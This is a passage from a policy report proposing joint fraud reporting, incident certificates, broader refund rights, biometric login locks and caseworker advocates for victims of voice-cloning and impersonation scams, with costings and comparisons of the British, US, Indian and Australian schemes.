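| Locks on what a voice or face can open | Analogy with the credit freeze | Banks and other account providers | An abuser locks a partner out | Locks remove one way of logging in, never all of them |
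| Advocate for complicated cases | Good evidence of need, little of effect | Levy on banks, platforms and telecoms firms | Criminals posing as advocates | No fees, and a callback with a case number |

### One report, three actions

The victim could report to her bank, the police or a national service, and whoever answered would open a single case with a single number. Three things would then happen in parallel:

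1. The sending bank issues a recall. The receiving bank holds whatever remains of the reported sum for 72 hours, and for longer only if it finds grounds for suspicion.
2. The service contacts the impersonated person, if the payer knows who that is, and offers to lock her accounts against her own voice and face. Only she can accept.
3. If the fraud involved online content, the platform receives the web address. It pauses a paid advertisement at once and decides about anything else within 48 hours.

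Actions that somebody can easily undo start with the report, and those that are hard to undo wait for a check.

The evidence is strongest for the recall. Police froze the whole sum in the Singapore video-call fraud after a quick report to the bank, while a New Zealand bank's slow recall may have missed money that was still in the scammer's account. These single cases are too few to establish how much more money a joint report would save. Using the same report to start the locks and the takedown follows the model of the US fraud alert, which one credit bureau passes on to the other two.

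American lawmakers from both parties want something similar. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) counted at least a dozen federal agencies and portals that take fraud complaints, each with its own form, and found that many victims get confused and give up. They recommend one cohesive system. GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) found at least 13 agencies working against scams, largely independently. In October, Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee urged Congress to create a central place where victims can report losses and seek help, according to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026).

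Senator Katie Britt introduced a bill for a White House scam office on 18 November. Schoeff (2026) reports in *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* that the office would coordinate agencies and companies and improve help for victims, but that the Senate may not act on the bill this year.

These plans would usefully simplify reporting and improve the statistics. But a victim who fills in one form instead of three still loses the money if nobody at the receiving bank acts that day. Under the proposed design, firms would have to act once a victim files a report.

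That takes legislation, because firms currently have reasons not to share information. A telecoms company told the House Financial Services Committee's staff that the regulator had fined companies for sharing information with one another. Another firm spent more than six months negotiating the privacy terms of one data-sharing arrangement. In June 2026 the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit clarified that banks may exchange information about certain frauds and scams, but the committee is still asking the telecoms regulator and the FTC for equivalent guidance.

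The form should also ask what happened and leave the classification to staff, so that a frightened parent does not have to know the terminology. Banks tend to call an unauthorised payment "fraud" and an authorised one a "scam", because the distinction decides who bears the loss. The FTC does not distinguish between the two. Britt's office would write a common "lexicon of fraud" for federal agencies.

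### The incident certificate

The American identity theft report has force because lying on it is a crime and the law specifies what a credit bureau must do when it receives one. An incident certificate would give people like Sarah a document with both features. She would sign a statement, under penalty for lying, that someone had imitated her voice on a call to her mother. The national service would check her identity, link the statement to her mother's case and issue the certificate.

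The certificate would record a sworn complaint. It would not be an official finding that the complaint is true, or that the criminal used AI. It would require:

- credit bureaus to block false entries, as they already must in the US;
- banks and other firms to stop accepting her voice or face alone as proof of identity;
- platforms to pause paid advertisements that use her likeness, decide about other content within 48 hours, explain any refusal and block identical copies of what they remove;
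- any firm that dealt with the criminal in her name to give her the records, without demanding a police report.

The strongest support for this comes from the test in which researchers reported fake nude images to X. X removed the images reported as copyright violations, a kind of report it could not safely ignore, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. Firms would probably ignore a certificate too if they could do so safely.

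For that reason, the holder of a certificate needs somewhere to complain if it goes unanswered. Identity theft victims in the United States have a right to the thief's transaction records, but the right is weak partly because they cannot sue a business that ignores their request. An ombudsman with the power to order compliance would cost a victim less than going to court.

The certificate should have less force against unpaid posts than against advertisements, because a politician could truthfully swear that a satirical video misuses his face. For unpaid posts, it should require a prompt decision without dictating the outcome. The post would stay up until then, unless it solicits money or shows the person in an intimate image, and whoever posted it could appeal against removal.

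### Why refunds should not depend on AI

Britain's refund rule depends on whether a criminal deceived the customer about who would receive the money or what it was for, and that is the right test. A special refund for AI-enabled fraud would fail most of the people it was meant for, because they could not prove that AI was used.

A telephone call usually leaves no recording. Deborah Del Mastro has a call log, her transfer receipts and her memory of a voice that sounded like her daughter's. Even a recording would contain only compressed phone audio, which lacks much of the detail that detection software relies on, and the software would at best return a probability. Only the criminal knows whether the voice was cloned or came from a skilled mimic, a genuine clip of the daughter, or a stranger sobbing too hard for anyone to tell the difference.

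There is also no good reason in principle to make redress depend on whether AI was used. A mother deceived by a human mimic has lost as much as one deceived by software, and her bank had the same chance to stop the payment. Such a test would mainly give firms a new reason to refuse claims. The EU's agreed text for bank-impersonation refunds already limits the evidence a bank can demand.

So nobody can limit the cost to AI fraud. This part of the design is a general refund right for deceived payers, and its supporters should defend it as one.

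The design would keep Britain's caution standard, its £85,000 cap and its excess of up to £100, but would change the scope. It would treat each fraud as one claim, including money the victim moved to her own account, if the criminals then took it. It would also cover any payment that a payment firm carried, at home or abroad, including transfers like Del Mastro's. It would not cover cash handed to a courier, because no payment firm carried it and anyone could falsely claim a handover.

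The sending and receiving firms would split the cost, with the sending firm paying everything when the recipient is abroad. Either could then reclaim money from a platform or telecoms firm that had breached a duty. British evidence supports splitting the cost, but the cross-border rule and the right to reclaim money are untested.

### Published proposals for paying victims

Several governments and industry groups have proposed compensation that does not depend on finding a bank at fault.

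| Proposal | Who would pay | What a victim would get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Blame Fund, Britain | A levy of 2.9p on each Faster Payment over £30 | Compensation from a common fund | Never adopted |
| Automatic refunds, Australia | Banks, telecoms firms and platforms | Up to A$3,000 | Proposed in May 2026 |
| Small-loss compensation, India | Banks and the central bank, in the draft version | 85% of the net loss, up to ₹25,000 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
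| Victims Restoration Program, US | Criminals, through seized and forfeited money | Repayment as far as the law allows | President requested a plan in March 2026 |

Fraud Intelligence's *UK banks consider transaction levy to fund fraud compensation* describes the British fund that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, proposed to Pay.UK, the operator of Faster Payments, before refunds became compulsory. The fund would have allowed victims to be paid even when every firm had behaved properly. But a flat levy charges careful and careless banks the same, so it gives neither a reason to improve.

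India has gone furthest. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026) announced final rules in June that extend customer protection beyond unauthorised payments to other kinds of electronic banking fraud. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, an individual whose gross loss is at most ₹50,000 may receive 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower. A victim who recovered nothing would get ₹17,000 for a ₹20,000 loss and ₹25,000 for a ₹50,000 loss. Anyone who lost more than ₹50,000 would get nothing from this scheme.

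The sharp cutoff at ₹50,000 is hard to justify, but the customer's 15% share is a reasonable answer to the worry that refunds make people careless. The draft also required victims to tell both the bank and a national helpline within five days, according to Business Today's *RBI sets Rs 50,000 cap on small-value digital fraud claims* (2026). The draft put the burden of proving a customer's liability on the bank. Outlook Money (2026) reported that banks and the Reserve Bank would share the cost.

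Australia's plan would spread the cost more widely than India's, though critics quoted in SBS's *New plan to get up to $3,000 back in pockets* warn that it could encourage low-level scams. In Australian Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026), the interviewer described a refund from the victim's own bank. This would be easier for victims, who would not need to know which firm failed. For losses above the limit, Australians would rely on the complaints system, which Consumer Action Law Centre's *Scam prevention laws must plug the gaps and guarantee fair compensation* calls overly complex and "stacked against the consumer". The Financial Rights Legal Centre (2026) and other consumer groups want fair compensation guaranteed whenever a business fails in its duties.

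The American executive order *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (White House, 2026) gave the Attorney General 90 days to recommend a program that would repay victims with money recovered from the criminal groups behind the frauds, at no cost to honest firms. Recovered money can supplement refunds but cannot replace them, because the authorities recover too little. The FBI told Congress that it returned $336 million to scam victims in 2025, a year in which Americans reported nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses. Shared across all those losses, that money would have given a family that lost $5,400 about $100. Other agencies also returned money, including $1.83 billion from the FTC, but that total covers many kinds of fraud, and the government keeps no combined account.

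City AM's *Banks push for tech giants to share scam ad costs* reports a proposal from the Payments Association under which technology platforms would help fund fraud prevention and liability would depend on where a fraud began. The article cites an estimate of 95 billion scam-advertisement impressions in Britain in 2025. Payment firms have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but their argument is sound when a platform kept running an advertisement after complaints, though weaker when a criminal phoned the victim.

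### Locking what a voice or face can open

The nearest equivalent of a credit freeze for someone whose voice or face has been copied is a lock at each point where a firm accepts that person's voice or face as proof of identity.

The obvious candidates for a lock are telephone banking that recognises customers by voice, remote account opening in which an applicant photographs a document and films their face, and account recovery that relies on a selfie. Once a lock is in place, the firm has to ask for something a cloned voice or face cannot supply, such as a passcode, a key stored on the customer's own phone or a visit to a branch.

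The service can send the lock to each provider where the person says she has an account. Preventing a criminal from opening new accounts in her name is harder, because he can apply to any bank. Firms would need a shared register to check before they accept a remote application. The register could hold a name, a date of birth, document numbers and a flag. It would not need voice recordings or face scans.

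The House Financial Services Committee notes that, under American law, a shared database used to help decide who is eligible for an account could make its operator a "consumer reporting agency", with duties of accuracy and exposure to lawsuits. The three credit bureaus already have those duties, so it may be simplest to add the flag to the credit file, alongside the fraud alert. The specialist agencies that vet applications for current accounts would need the flag too.

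The case for locks rests on an imperfect analogy, because a lock would fail at any firm that had not joined. A lock would also do little against a criminal who already has the victim's phone. The Identity Theft Resource Center recorded unauthorised access to a phone or computer in 27% of cases where a client's information had been exposed or stolen. Its categories do not show how many account takeovers involved a cloned voice, so the number that locks would prevent is unknown.

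Nor can any lock stop a call to a parent, which leaves the family code word.

### When to assign an advocate

Most people with one misused card do not need a caseworker. The design would assign a caseworker automatically when a victim has two or more linked incidents, or when financial effects such as debt or refused credit last longer than, say, 60 days. Anyone else could ask for one, because a British police unit that chose whom to help by official criteria missed many victims who felt vulnerable.

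Incidents are a sensible trigger because one tends to lead to another. Among the Identity Theft Resource Center's clients, 6% of those with one incident reported unauthorised access to a device, compared with 40% of those with four or more. A common combination, reported by 158 people, was the takeover of an existing account and the opening of a new one. An advocate can make sure the client deals with them in the right order.

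About a quarter of the centre's clients had more than one incident. Suppose a quarter of the 100,000 cases that the Australian charity IDCARE handles each year qualified, and each cost ten times A$190, the likely upper limit for an average case. The total would be A$47.5 million, a little over 2% of the A$2.03 billion that Australians reported losing to scams in 2024. A compulsory levy on banks, platforms and telecoms firms could cover this, and would leave advocates freer to criticise those firms than voluntary donations do.

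Few people with lasting financial effects in the centre's survey considered their concern resolved, although they already had an advisor. The design gives the advocate a certificate that institutions have to answer, which those advisors mostly lacked. The evidence does not show that an advocate resolves such cases, and whether the certificate would be enough is a guess.

An American bill, the GUARD Act, would help with staffing. The bill, which the House passed in September, would let police forces spend existing federal grants on training in how to help fraud victims and on a named contact for banks (Reddick, 2026, *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*).

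### A father, a daughter and £18,000

Suppose a father in Britain gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice. The caller says she has injured somebody in a car accident and needs money for a lawyer. He sends £10,000 by Faster Payment to an account in a stranger's name. The "lawyer" then persuades him to move £8,000 to his own account at a crypto exchange and to read out a login code, and the criminals empty the account. They also use the daughter's details to open a credit card, and set up a profile in her name to ask her friends for loans.

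Under the British rule, his bank must refund the £10,000 less an excess of up to £100, so he receives at least £9,900, or 55% of the £18,000. If the bank waives the excess or treats him as vulnerable, he gets the full £10,000, or 56%. The rule doesn't cover the £8,000, both because it went to a crypto exchange and because it went to his own account. Frontier Economics notes that a payment between a person's own accounts can qualify if evidence shows the customer did not control the receiving account. He could try that argument if the criminals had set up the exchange account and held the login from the start, but it looks weak if he opened the account himself.

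If this happened in the US, with the same sums in dollars and the $10,000 sent by Zelle, he would have no claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act for that payment, because he made it himself. Zelle's own refund policy probably would not cover a scam by someone impersonating his daughter either. He also authorised the transfer of the $8,000 to the exchange, but the criminals withdrew it from there using a code they had got by fraud. Whether the Act covers the exchange account is unsettled. If it doesn't, he gets nothing, but if it does and he reports within two business days, he should recover at least $7,950.

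The design treats the whole episode as one fraud.

| | Britain's rule | US law | The design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to the stranger | £9,900 | Nothing | £9,900 |
| 8,000 to his own exchange account | Probably nothing | Nothing, or $7,950 | £8,000 |
| Total | £9,900 | $0 to $7,950 | £17,900 |
| Share of the loss | 55% | 0% to 44% | 99% |

His bank would pay £8,950 of the £17,900, the stranger's bank £4,950 and the exchange £4,000. If the recall had recovered £6,000 from the stranger's account, the three firms' combined cost would fall to £11,900. They could not reclaim money from the platform that hosted the fake profile, because the profile played no part in deceiving the father. In every column, he could lose out through his own conduct, for example by reporting late in the US or through gross negligence in Britain.

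The daughter paid nothing, so neither refund system gives her any money. What else she can obtain varies more.

| Her problem | Britain | United States | The design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal has a clone of her voice | No specific right | No specific federal right | Certificate, and locks on voice and face logins |
| Credit card in her name | Right to correction of inaccurate data, normally within a month | Block on the false entry within four business days, plus a free freeze and fraud alert | The same block, freeze and alert, all from one report |
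| Fake profile | Platforms must remove illegal content once they know of it, but with no fixed number of hours | The platform's own complaint form, with no federal deadline | Decision within 48 hours, and a block on identical copies |
| Someone to help | Perhaps a call from the police victim unit | Free advice if she finds it | An advocate, because she has several linked incidents |
| Money for the harm to her | None without a lawsuit | None without a lawsuit | None without a lawsuit |

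The last row shows a limit of the design. A fixed payment to impersonated people would be simple to run, but nobody has measured the harm well enough to set the amount, and paying for each certificate would encourage false ones. An impersonated person's best chance of compensation would be a claim against a firm that ignored the certificate.

Currently, she learns about the clone from her father and about the credit card from a bill, perhaps weeks later. Under the design, her father's report would prompt a message to her the same day, and a freeze that evening might stop the second card.

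### What it would cost

The refund extensions would be the expensive part. According to Frontier Economics' estimates for 2025, refunding all losses through crypto exchanges and on international transfers from personal accounts would cost £213 million a year. Firms paid £316 million under the existing rule in its first 18 months, or about £211 million a year, so the extensions would roughly double the annual cost of refunds.

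That is an upper limit, because some claims would fail and banks already refund some of these losses voluntarily. The crypto figure is an estimate, scaled up from 13 firms that handle 56% of Faster Payments transactions. But although the existing rule left the industry's total refund bill unchanged, the annual bill rose by £18 million at one firm and fell by £14 million at another.

The old levy of 2.9p per payment would not cover the £213 million. Faster Payments carried about five billion payments in 2024, so the levy would raise about £145 million if every payment qualified, and less in practice because it would have exempted payments of £30 or under. The rate would have to be at least one and a half times as high.

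Extending the rule would also increase firms' spending on checks and claims, but it should reduce criminals' incentive to steer victims towards crypto exchanges and foreign accounts. If a government could extend the rule to only one of these, crypto exchanges would probably be the better choice because they account for more than twice the losses of foreign accounts.

### False reports

The certificate would do more for its holder than the identity theft report, so people would have more reason to lie to get one. The identity theft report may already attract false claims.

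Honest but mistaken reports may be the larger problem. British firms decided that about 136,800 claims in 18 months, or roughly 250 a day, did not qualify for a refund. Some were disputes with genuine traders, and if every report had triggered an automatic hold, some of those traders would have lost access to money they had earned. The design limits the damage by holding only the reported sum for 72 hours, letting the receiving bank release it as soon as it recognises an ordinary business, and excluding complaints about quality or delivery. A trader whose rent payment bounces because of a wrongful hold should be able to claim the cost from the sending bank.

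Payments like the father's £8,000 are a harder problem, because a dishonest customer could send money to his own exchange account, move it to a wallet he secretly controls and report a theft. Britain's low rate of confirmed false claims is weak evidence that such fraud would be rare, since the rule mostly excludes these payments. The exchange can check whether the withdrawal came from a new device or went to a wallet that other victims have reported. But a criminal with remote access uses the victim's own computer, so a real theft can look the same to the exchange as a false claim.

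The design should therefore pay the £10,000 within the usual five business days and allow up to 35 business days for the £8,000. It should require the exchange to produce its records and place the burden of proof on the firms. Some false claims would succeed. A government that finds this unacceptable could adopt India's approach for own-account payments and refund 85%, which would leave the father with £16,700 in total.

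### Locks as a weapon

Someone who wants to control or punish another person could lock that person's accounts. Among the Identity Theft Resource Center's clients who identified as survivors of domestic violence and reported a compromise of their information, 53% had experienced unauthorised access to a device, almost twice the rate for all clients. The centre's advisors regularly hear that the person responsible lived with the client. An abusive partner who has the victim's phone can read verification codes sent to it.

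A lock should therefore never cut anyone off from an account. It should block access by voice or face and leave the other ways in open. The firm should confirm a new lock through a second channel and let the customer name a contact address that a partner cannot see. Lifting the lock should require a branch visit or a document check, because an impersonator could get past a lock that opens to a voice.

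That safeguard can burden some blind and disabled customers, who depend on voice or face login and may find a branch visit difficult. Locks should therefore be optional, even for people whose voices criminals have certainly cloned.

### Privacy

A single case would bring together bank details, family relationships, web addresses and perhaps a recording of a victim in distress. Each firm should receive only the information it needs. The bank gets the payment reference, the platform gets the web address, and the firm that uses voice login gets a name and an instruction. A woman whose voice was used to defraud her father should be able to see that this happened, and when, without seeing his bank statements.

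Data minimisation conflicts with fraud detection because banks and platforms find criminals by combining what each knows. The House Financial Services Committee points out that a bank cannot see the advertisement and a platform cannot see the bank account. A reasonable compromise is to let firms share facts about the criminal, such as account numbers, telephone numbers and wallet addresses, much more freely than facts about the victim.

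The register of locks would attract thieves, since it would list people whom criminals had already impersonated. The case files would be a greater risk, because recovery scammers look for people who have recently lost money, and a leaked file would show how much each victim lost. The service should delete case details once the refund and any appeals are complete, and keep only the flag and the certificate number.
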